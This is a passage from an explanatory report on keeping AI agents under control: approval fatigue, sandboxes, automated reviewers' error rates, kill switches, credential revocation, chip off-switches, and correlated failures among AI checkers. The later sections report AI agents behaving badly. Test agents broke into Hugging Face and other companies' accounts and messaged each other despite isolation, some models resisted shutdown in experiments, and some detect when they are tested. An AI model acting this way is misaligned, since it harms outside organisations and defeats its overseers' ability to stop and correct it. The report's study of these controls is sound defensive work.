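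A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers replaced the text of one request, partway through a coding session, with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

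Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated reviewer, a separate AI model that decides whether each action may run. The published figures are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

The automated reviewer alone stopped 937 commands, or 89.0%. Requiring approval from both the reviewer and a person would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. If their errors had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the reviewer missed, but they caught only 6. Commands that were hard for the reviewer therefore seem to have been hard for people too, as with the programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment.

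The testers had less at stake than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the automated reviewer. The company also studied real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

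Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that approve certain commands in advance. Some of these rules are so broad that they allow almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rules among staff at OpenAI. As with the guards in German factories, a check that constantly interrupts work gives people a reason to bypass it.

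### Asking less often

A *sandbox* limits which files an agent can change and which servers it can contact. The operating system enforces these limits on the agent and any program it starts, so the agent can work inside the sandbox without asking for permission. In internal use at Anthropic, sandboxing cut permission requests by 84%. The company stresses that a sandbox must restrict both file and network access. Without network limits, an agent could send out confidential files, and without file limits, it could change the system and escape the sandbox.

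At that rate, a session with 60 requests would have about ten. Even early in a session, when people in the experiment were more alert, they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Most of the safety benefit therefore probably comes from the limits, which work whether or not anyone is paying attention.

Some actions, such as paying an invoice, take effect outside an agent's sandbox, so they need a separate permission check. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use of Codex with a set of 10,000 actions. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval, but an automated reviewer examined them instead. It approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

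### How often automated reviewers are wrong

An automated reviewer can block a harmless action (a false positive) or allow a dangerous one (a false negative). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both rates for an early version. The table also includes Anthropic's later results and results from OpenAI.

| Test | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
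| Anthropic: 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents | 0.4% | – |
| Anthropic: 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | – | 17% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | – | 5.7% |
| Anthropic: the dangerous commands from the tester experiment | – | 11% |
| Anthropic: artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after improvements | – | 7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: real requests that users had approved | 0.9% | – |
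| Trębacz and colleagues: artificial cases of an agent exceeding its task | – | 9.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: artificial cases of an agent following planted instructions | – | 0.7% |

These figures cannot be used to rank the two companies' reviewers, because the tests differ. Even within one test, the miss rate depends heavily on which cases are counted. The 0.7% covers three kinds of attack, and including destructive deletions and data tampering raises it to 9.8%, although Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the additional misses minor. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test of Anthropic's reviewer on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which it missed 81%. Some risky actions in that test never reached the reviewer, which violates Anderson's first requirement but is not an error by the reviewer.

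Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real mistakes by agents. But it is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The early reviewer used a fast filter to examine each action and a slower one to re-examine whatever the first had flagged. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower filter cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. Wiring two stop channels so that both must agree to stop the machine has the same trade-off, with fewer false stops but more missed hazards.

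Dangerous actions are rare, so most blocks are still false alarms. If ten actions in 10,000 are dangerous, a reviewer with these error rates blocks about eight of them and 40 harmless ones. A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent can try another approach. But each new attempt gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. If it has an independent 17% chance of missing each dangerous attempt, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Both companies therefore interrupt the agent after three refusals in a row.

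The two reviewers also receive different information. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and tool results so that neither a persuasive justification nor an instruction planted in a document can sway the decision. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the reviewer less accurate. However, without it, the reviewer cannot always trace a detail to its source. For example, it would see the account number in a payment request but not the invoice the agent copied it from. OpenAI gives its reviewer the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing context.

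Neither reviewer is a reference monitor in Anderson's sense, because nobody can completely analyse a large AI model. OpenAI states that its reviewer is "not a deterministic security guarantee", and Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Either reviewer may also make the same errors as the model it checks. For the invoice, it is safer to keep the rule check as ordinary code and let the AI reviewer refuse payments that the rules allow, but never approve one that they forbid.

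### What the cyber agencies advise

The Five Eyes guidance, "Careful adoption of agentic AI services", appeared in 2026, according to the British business magazine New Business. On 20 August the NCSC, which co-wrote the guidance, published its own interim advice after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned or unintended actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice.

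| | Joint guidance | NCSC's August advice |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | Only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Each organisation decides how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk to accept |
| Human approval | Designers or operators decide when it is necessary; always before high-impact actions | Depends on the consequences: people may approve actions in advance, monitor them, or not review them at all |
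| Identity | A cryptographic identity for each agent, listed in a trusted register | A separate identity for each agent, distinct from human users |
| Credentials | Temporary, with fresh proof of identity before every privileged call | As short-lived as possible; a proxy can keep them out of the agent's hands |
| Limits | Permission checks on every request; agents may not change their own privileges | A sandbox for every agent, with network access denied by default where possible |

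The two documents agree on most technical controls and differ mainly in the level of autonomy they address. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to start with low-risk tasks and expand access gradually, but their guidance also includes controls for riskier work, such as requiring several agents and a person to approve a high-stakes action. The NCSC's August advice is mainly for organisations that already intend to give agents considerable autonomy. It describes four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, where the AI model runs locally.

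The joint guidance relies heavily on human approval but sets no limit on how many requests one person should handle. Results from Claude Code suggest that such a limit matters, because people who rejected 39% of plans refused only 3% of individual requests. A company might get more protection from asking people to judge a few consequential decisions than from asking them to approve every command.

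The two documents would lead to different rules for an agent that pays invoices. On a strict reading of the joint guidance, the agent could prepare payments but a person would have to release them, since a wrong payment can be costly and hard to recover. Under the NCSC's advice, a company that accepted the risk could let the agent pay small invoices to known suppliers by itself. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running such experiments during office hours at first, when more people are available to watch, and extending them to nights and weekends only after the controls have proved effective.

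## Stopping a software agent that is already running

Suppose the invoice agent has started paying a fraudster. Each payment is just under £2,000, so nobody has to approve it, and the bank details match a supplier record that somebody altered last week. The company notices at two in the afternoon and wants the agent to stop.

A software agent has no single off switch, although a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 is titled the AI Kill Switch Act. An agent depends on a running program, credentials, a network connection, a model that usually runs on another company's computers, and the chips that model runs on, and a stop can act on any of these.

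| Where the stop acts | Who controls it | What stops | What can continue | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent program's process | The company using the agent | New requests from that program | Programs it started, queued payments, scheduled jobs | Another program restarts it automatically |
| Subprocesses and delegated agents | That company, or whoever hosts them | All the work the company can find | Anything missing from its records | The stop signal does not reach every delegate |
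| Credentials | The service that issued them | Actions that require a fresh check | Actions already accepted, credentials created earlier | A service does not check, or relies on an old answer |
| Network | The company or its cloud provider | Traffic to and from the machine | Local work, and jobs already handed to other services | A second route stays open |
| The service running the model | Usually an AI company | New decisions by the model | Scripts the agent has already written | The agent program switches to another model |
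| Chips | The data centre's operator | Everything running on them | Copies of the agent on other chips | Backup power takes over |

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, concludes that developers, deployers and infrastructure operators can each stop part of a running software agent, but none of them can stop all of it. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but missing, what was lacking was usually the technical means for agents and physical systems, and legal authority for informational and economic harms. The 80% probably overstates how often stops are missing, because incidents stopped early are less likely to enter a database of harms.

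### Ending the process

The obvious first step is to cancel the agent's run. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop commands of six open-source frameworks, the ready-made software that companies use to build agents. The tests needed no AI model. Each ran a small workflow that wrote a line to a log when a real tool would have sent an email or taken a payment, and Khan checked whether any line appeared after the stop.

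None of the six frameworks reliably prevented further actions. Tools often run in a separate thread, a part of the program that works alongside the rest. Cancelling made the framework stop waiting for the tool, but the thread kept running, so a payment could go out after the operator had been told the run was cancelled. Timeouts had the same problem in several frameworks. One framework avoided it by not allowing a timeout on any tool it could not cancel.

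Pausing for approval was also unreliable. When a model requested two actions at once and only one needed approval, five frameworks paused that action and let the other go ahead. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with real AI models on unmodified frameworks. The rate in ordinary use may be much lower, because models working on realistic customer-service tasks made their changes one at a time.

Khan's remedy is to route every action through a separate program, which refuses all further actions from a run once somebody cancels that run. The program blocked every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond to each action. Like Anderson's reference monitor, it works only if no action can bypass it.

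A remote stop command also needs a check on who sent it, unlike a factory's emergency stop button, which anyone may press because anyone standing next to it can see the danger. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's.

### Work that outlives the agent

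An agent can delegate work to other agents, which may keep running unnoticed after the company stops the first one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this failure to poor management of agents' identities and recommends that each agent pass a stop signal on to the agents it has started.

Queued work is harder to stop. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case much like that of the invoice agent. The agent has queued a job and reserved the money for it. The company cancels the task and revokes the agent's token, and the agent's process ends. A worker program on another machine still takes the job from the queue and completes the payment.

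Shutting down the worker program would prevent that payment, but the program may also be handling valid jobs for another department. Zhu and Wang therefore record whose authority each job relies on. A job can continue after the stop only if it has separate authority that is still valid.

Asking each service whether it has finished can also give the wrong answer. One service may correctly report that it has nothing waiting to go out, and then send a message. If the next service then correctly reports, before the message arrives, that nothing has come in, both appear finished while the work is still active. Zhu and Wang's method matches every message sent with a message received, and classifies the work as stopped, not stopped or unknown. A service that fails to answer in time counts as unknown.

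In small tests with simulated services, a scheduled action still went through late in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that withdrew the agent's authority centrally without telling the service that would carry out the action. The action was blocked in the two runs that withdrew the authority and also told the service. The block therefore has to be at the service that can still act, such as the bank or the mail server.

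Stopping a running agent depends on good records of what it started. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a shutdown controller that uses these records to cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. The controller then looks for anything that could restart. Agents must not be able to edit the records. If the records are incomplete, the operator may have to stop unrelated work as well.

### Revoking a credential or letting it expire

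Cutting off an agent's credentials works even if nobody can find its process. The company can revoke them by telling services to stop accepting them, or make them expire unless somebody renews them.

Suppose an agent acts every two seconds and its credential lasts an hour. If services check only the expiry time, an agent that goes wrong just after receiving the credential can take 3,600 / 2 = 1,800 more actions. With a five-minute credential, it can take 150. If each action loses just under £2,000, the total loss could reach about £3.6 million with the one-hour credential and about £300,000 with the five-minute one.

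Shorter-lived credentials make an agent more dependent on the service that issues them. In the table, that service is down for ten minutes, and each agent renews its credential only when the old one expires.

| Credential lasts | Most actions after the decision to stop | Average | Renewals per day | Agents halted by the outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,800 | 900 | 24 | About 17% |
| 5 minutes | 150 | 75 | 288 | All |
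| 1 minute | 30 | 15 | 1,440 | All |

Renewing early helps when credentials are long-lived. An agent that renews its one-hour credential after 30 minutes can keep working through a ten-minute outage of the renewal service, but a five-minute credential would expire before the service returned, however early the agent renewed it.

Revocation can be faster than expiry, but the message has to reach every service. If an agent can use 20 services and each independently has a 1% chance of missing the message, the chance that at least one still accepts the credential is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If a service reuses the result of its last check for ten minutes, an agent that acts every two seconds can take up to 300 more actions. Copies of the agent make this worse, since each can present the same credential. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal framework for agents' authority in which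 one revocation cancels every credential derived from the original. Even then, another company would refuse a copy of the agent only after receiving the revocation.

A credential's expiry can stop an agent without a stop message, but not if a background program renews the credential automatically. A driverless cart's heartbeat signal has the same weakness. An agent might also use a five-minute credential to create a permanent key or schedule a job that never checks the credential again. The issuer therefore has to prevent agents from using a credential to create anything that outlasts it.

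*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes revoking an agent's access as harder than revoking a departing employee's, because many more events can require it, such as a finished task, a changed prompt, a leaked key or planted instructions. It also distinguishes suspending an agent from retiring it. Operators may be more willing to suspend an agent on weak evidence if they can easily restore it after a false alarm.

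### A revocation check that failed open

Web browsers show how revocation can fail when a browser can't find out whether a certificate has been revoked. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by an outside authority. If someone steals the site's secret key, the authority can revoke the certificate, and a browser can check with the authority's server whether the certificate is still valid. When that server did not reply, browsers often accepted the certificate anyway, because refusing would have blocked legitimate websites whenever the server was slow or down.

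A thief who has stolen a website's private key and can redirect visitors to a false site can often also block the browser's request to check whether the certificate has been revoked. The revocation server might answer 99.9% of ordinary requests and still give no protection in most attacks, because the attacker causes the failure. The usual calculation treats a missing answer as a random event, so it would greatly overstate how well this check works. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, which sets industry rules for certificates, voted to cut the maximum certificate lifetime in stages to 47 days by 2029, which reduces the reliance on revocation.

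A payment service that cannot reach the credential issuer should refuse the payment. Otherwise, an agent that can disrupt the connection can keep making payments after its credential is revoked.

### Cutting the network or the model

Cutting a machine's network connection stops an agent on it from reaching outside systems, such as a bank's, even if nobody knows which program is at fault. It does not stop a job that the agent has already given to a cloud service. It can also lock out the people investigating, as happened to Facebook's engineers during the company's 2021 outage, so the operator needs a separate way to reach the machine.

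Infosecurity Magazine reports that, in its August 2026 advice, the NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, restricting network access and contact with the model where necessary. The agency also wants named people to be responsible for an agent's operation, with real-time monitoring and the ability to step in.

An agent program that loses access to its model gets no new requests to carry out unless it switches to another model. The company using the agent can end its own access, or the AI company can withdraw the model from all customers. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Perez, Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everybody. Far fewer people would have been disrupted if it could have blocked only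 some users. Anthropic restored access in stages, ending on 1 July.

### Who stopped the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI credits Hugging Face's security team and AI agents with detecting and stopping the activity on the company's infrastructure. OpenAI's security team also noticed unusual activity internally, but Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion when the two companies made contact.

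Hugging Face stopped the agents' activity without knowing whose agents they were. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had announced the intrusion a week earlier and said it did not know which model was responsible. According to Perez, OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents four days after Hugging Face had stopped it.

Waiting for the source to stop the agents could have increased the harm. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from an intrusion that lasted a weekend, or roughly one every ten seconds. At that pace, four more days would have added about 34,000 events.

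Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, whereas OpenAI could have ended the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI's agents also got into accounts at other companies, including a Modal Labs customer's account. Each organisation that agents can reach therefore needs its own way to shut them out.

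### Off-switches inside AI chips

As a last resort, an operator can stop an agent by cutting power to the hardware it runs on. Shutting down a whole data centre this way requires cutting both its main and backup power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that this also stops any other important work there, and suggests keeping such work in separate buildings. Unplugging only the chips or servers running the agent is less disruptive, but the operator has to know which ones they are.

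These methods need somebody at the site who is willing to act. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a stop for chips that are stolen or in unknown hands. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control some simple operation that the chip needs, such as routing data. Authorisation works as follows:

1. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authorising body.
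2. That body signs a licence for this number with a secret key.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip is switched on, so unplugging a chip locks it until a new licence arrives. Because each number is new, nobody can reuse an old licence. The chip holds only the public key needed to check signatures, so taking it apart does not reveal how to forge a signature.

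Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to defeat every block without damaging the logic around it. Even with a 99.9% chance of success on each block, the chance of defeating all 10,000 would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

This figure assumes that the blocks fail independently. If they all check signatures with the same flawed circuit, an attacker who finds the flaw could unlock them all. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on a chip, including some that use no cryptography. The authorising body's secret key is another shared weakness, because anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups in different places and requiring several parties to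 act together to use the key.

More blocks also increase the risk of stopping a chip by mistake. If each block has a one-in-a-million chance per year of wrongly stopping its chip, about 1% of chips would fail this way each year. A data centre with 10,000 chips would lose about 100 a year.

The off-switch would be too slow to stop the invoice agent. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not stop legitimate users. An agent acting every two seconds takes 43,200 actions in one day. The basic design also could not single out one agent among the programs on a chip, though Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models or tasks. The off-switch is mainly intended to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more.

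The proposal has no prototype and has not been tested against attacks. Nobody has shown that thousands of blocks can fit into a working chip without disrupting its layout, or that every useful path through the chip would pass through some of them. Each round of licensing would also send about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which secure data centres may not allow. Chip designers would have to cooperate, and new chips take years to build and longer to replace old ones. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) had earlier proposed adding licences through the firmware of existing chips, perhaps within a year, but the later paper acknowledges that a skilled attacker might need to defeat only a single point in that scheme.

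*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes off-switches built into chips as largely theoretical. It states that the main objection to them is political, since many countries would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign authority could disable.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Financial markets have long had to deal with programs that act faster than people can stop them. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the US brokerage Knight Capital made about 4 million unwanted trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

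The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how Knight's order router malfunctioned. Knight had installed new software on the router, which sends customers' orders to the market, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. That server still held an old function, and the new software reused the signal that switched that function on. The old function could no longer tell when an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling.

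Knight had warnings but no automatic stop. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. A monitoring screen showed the growing positions but not their limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. One account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the router. By the end Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, and at the average rate the trades would have passed $2 million in under a second.

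Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. Staff tried to repair it while it was still trading, and removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. Knight would have lost much less money if staff had disconnected the router before diagnosing the fault.

To prevent this kind of failure, the market-access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) already required brokers to have controls that reject orders above preset financial limits and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. The financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer whose program trades through the broker cannot loosen them. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight's reviews never considered what would happen if the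 router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which SEC (2013) describes as the first enforcement action under the rule.

The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate check at the last point before orders reached the market. A limit there can block excess orders regardless of why the router is misbehaving. For the invoice agent, the bank could cap total payments at £20,000 a day, which would be the most the fraudster could take daily, however long the credential lasted. Such limits suit payments and trades better than emails or changes to software, where the harm from one action is harder to express as a number.

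### Undoing what the agent has done

After Knight's router was stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars in shares that it did not want. *Safe AI Evaluation* notes that shutting down an agent likewise may not reverse changes it has made to another organisation's system or recall information it has sent out.

A delay can keep an action reversible for longer. If the bank holds each of the agent's payments for 30 minutes and the company notices the fraud after 20, all 600 payments are still waiting and the bank can cancel them. However, every honest supplier also waits an extra half hour for payment. Emails to customers could be delayed too, but this would make an agent that answers urgent questions much less useful.

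The company needs a plan for each kind of action that has already taken effect: whom to call at the bank, how to restore a deleted file, and what to write to a customer who received a false statement. Google Cloud has proposed grouping an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse each group as a unit. The program that reverses them needs its own credentials, because the company has just revoked the agent's. It also needs a reliable record of which actions were wrong, or it will reverse legitimate payments.

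Some situations don't require a full stop. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework starts by slowing an agent's actions, then isolates sensitive systems, and shuts the agent down only in critical cases. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends running the kill switch on a separate control system that the agent cannot alter. The controls for slowing the agent and isolating sensitive systems should be protected in the same way.

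When a full stop is necessary, the order of the steps matters. If the company ends the agent's process first, it may lose the record of what the agent started while the queued payments continue. For the invoice agent, a sensible order would be:

1. Tell the bank to refuse the agent's payments, including those it is holding.
2. Stop issuing or renewing credentials for the agent and everything it started.
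3. Save the records, then cancel queued and scheduled work.
4. End the agent's processes and those of its delegates.
5. Check each service for remaining work, and start reversing the payments that went through.

If a service cannot confirm in the last step that it has no work left, the company should keep the block at the bank in place until it can.

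## Hardware safety assumptions that fail for software agents

A bank can block an agent's payments regardless of what the agent does next, much as a contactor cuts a motor's power. Other hardware methods transfer less well to software agents. Calculations for valves and relays assume that failures occur at random at a measurable rate, that a second component adds protection, that a component stays as it was when engineers approved it, and that a machine does not interfere with its own stop. Hardware does not always meet these assumptions, since the second breaker at Salem added no protection, but a software agent can violate all four at once.

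### Failures at a known random rate

Hardware failure rates tend to follow the "bathtub" curve described in *AIReSim* (2026), a paper on breakdowns in AI computing clusters. Many components fail early from manufacturing defects or late from ageing, and most failures in between are random. Engineers can therefore count how often a type of valve fails in service and apply that rate to the next one. Safety standards rely on such figures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that IEC 61508 ties the target probability of failure to the consequences of a dangerous failure.

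Software does not wear out. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes its failures as systematic, meaning that each has a definite cause that remains until somebody changes the design. If a program misreads invoices with two currencies, it will misread every one, so its failure rate depends on how often such invoices arrive.

A language model's errors can depend far more on the input than on chance, even though the model can answer the same question differently each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) shows Anthropic's Sonnet 4 switching between two answers to one multiple-choice question in almost every sample. But in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues had three models read the official hazard codes of nine chemical substances from saved web pages, ten times each, and the weakest model's 30 errors all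 came from three substances that it got wrong every time.

Tunctürk and colleagues estimate a range for the probability of failure on a stated mix of inputs. For the best model, which made no errors in 90 attempts, the range is 0.05% to 3.6% if every attempt counts as separate evidence. Counting each of the nine substances only once widens the range to between 0.4% and 33.5%, which is probably closer to what can be concluded from nine substances.

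Even a well-supported range for a control's failure rate stops applying when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose a payment check wrongly allows one in 10,000 variations of a fraudulent request. An agent that tries a random variation every two seconds will find one that passes in about five and a half hours on average, and 100 copies sharing the work will need about three minutes. The same request will then succeed every time. An agent that rewords a refused request until it passes is doing the same search, even if it doesn't intend fraud.

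Limiting the number of attempts helps more here than modestly improving the check. If the check locks after three refusals, the agent's chance of getting past it falls to about 0.03%, provided that all copies of the agent share one count of refusals.

### Duplicates that make the same mistakes

Two valves of the same type can fail separately because each has its own wear and defects, but two copies of a model have no such differences. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses, because they often learn from similar data by similar methods.

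*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions and how 71 models answered 14,042 questions from another collection. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

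Models can agree on a wrong answer because they share training or because the answer is tempting. Either way, the agreement makes a majority vote less reliable. In a test described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

For a yes-or-no safety decision, what matters is how often models fail on the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Kohli converts the average correlation between two models' errors, φ, into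 a number of independent votes for a panel of k models:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models with a φ of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some answers counted as errors are only minority opinions. In another panel, described in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

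Choosing a second model from a different company is weak evidence that the two models will fail independently. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using an auditor from another model family did not reduce the errors it shared with the model it checked. Results also vary greatly by task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found an error correlation of only 0.12 between a Claude and a Gemini model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between models from those two families on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

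Engineers therefore have to measure how much two models differ. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) did this for 38 models by testing how well a compression program could shrink their texts together, which reveals shared patterns. The most different pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. The overall relationship was modest, so the method may help narrow the choice of models but cannot replace a test on the actual task.

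*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) is the closest test of a permission check. It evaluated four AI reviewers and a program with 174 fixed rules on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI reviewers | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI reviewer | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

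*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes using the beta factor (β) for AI systems that audit other AI systems. The two reviewers' results correspond to a β of about 46%, higher than the 40% for shutdown valves at the worst Norwegian plants. Both reviewers were Anthropic models, but reviewers from other companies shared errors to a similar degree.

The fixed rules worked well with an AI reviewer because they match patterns in the text of an action and use no model. Yang detected no correlation between the rules' errors and the reviewer's but did not establish that they were independent. The developers had also used most of the cases to improve the rules. The rules missed 53% of 87 dangerous actions from areas they did not cover, such as cloud accounts. The errors of rules and reviewers overlapped more in another team's collection, where every check missed most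 cases.

Voting also adds a program that counts the votes, and that program can fail. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate a failure probability of 3.6% to 6.2% for a majority vote of their three models, no better than the best model alone. If the counting program failed on 5% of demands, most of the vote's advantage over the second-best model would disappear.

### Components that change after approval

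A relay ages, but it remains the same device until a technician replaces it, and the plant then has a record and can test the new one. A company that rents an AI model may not know that the provider has replaced it.

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one reviewer, but the service supplied Claude Opus 4.8 for 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, only a log field naming the model that had answered showed the substitution. The older model reviewed 79% of the dangerous actions from unfamiliar areas but only 32% of those in the set used to develop the rules, so the substitution could have distorted a comparison between the two groups of actions.

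Another reviewer shows how much a new version can change the results:

| Claude version | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 17% | 1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 20% |
| Sonnet 4.6, in an earlier test | 7% | 2% |

A company that approved the reviewer on the second row's figures and then received Sonnet 5 would have had about four and a half times as many misses. It might have welcomed the change, because false alarms, the more visible problem, had almost disappeared. The two Sonnet 4.6 results also differ, perhaps because Yang supplied the cases in another form and with different instructions. Approval therefore has to cover more than the model's name. Tieman and Markou list an agent's full configuration as its model, instructions, memory, tools, surrounding program and interaction history. For example, giving the invoice agent an email tool creates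 a way to cause harm that its payment check does not cover.

Companies can partly preserve the assumption by requesting an exact model version, recording which model answers each call, and blocking the action if it isn't the version requested. When Yang requested exact versions, the service supplied them every time. Retesting after each change takes more work. Littlewood and colleagues give a figure of 4,600 failure-free trials for 99% confidence in a failure probability of one in 1,000. At that rate, a company that changes its agent weekly would need about 240,000 trials a year.

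Evidence about how often checks make the same errors may stay valid longer than their individual error rates. Across Yang's repeated tests, the miss rates varied considerably, but pairs of AI reviewers always shared many errors, and the rules and reviewers shared few.

### Machines that act on their own stop

A contact that welds shut can disable an emergency stop, but it does not weld because someone is about to press the button. Perez contrasts an escalator with a capable AI system, which can work around an attempt to interrupt it. In experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. An agent can have a reason to do this even without a wish to survive, because being stopped prevents it from finishing its task.

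In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, agents worked against other controls. According to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. Independent investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the program that scored them worked. Agents that can communicate can also act together, so a company that uses several agents to check one another cannot assume they are separate channels.

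An emergency stop that an agent has disabled gives no more protection than a bypassed interlock. Ordinary tests may not reveal the problem, partly because some models detect when they are being tested. The most useful remedy is to put the stop where the agent cannot change it.

### Controls outside the agent's reach

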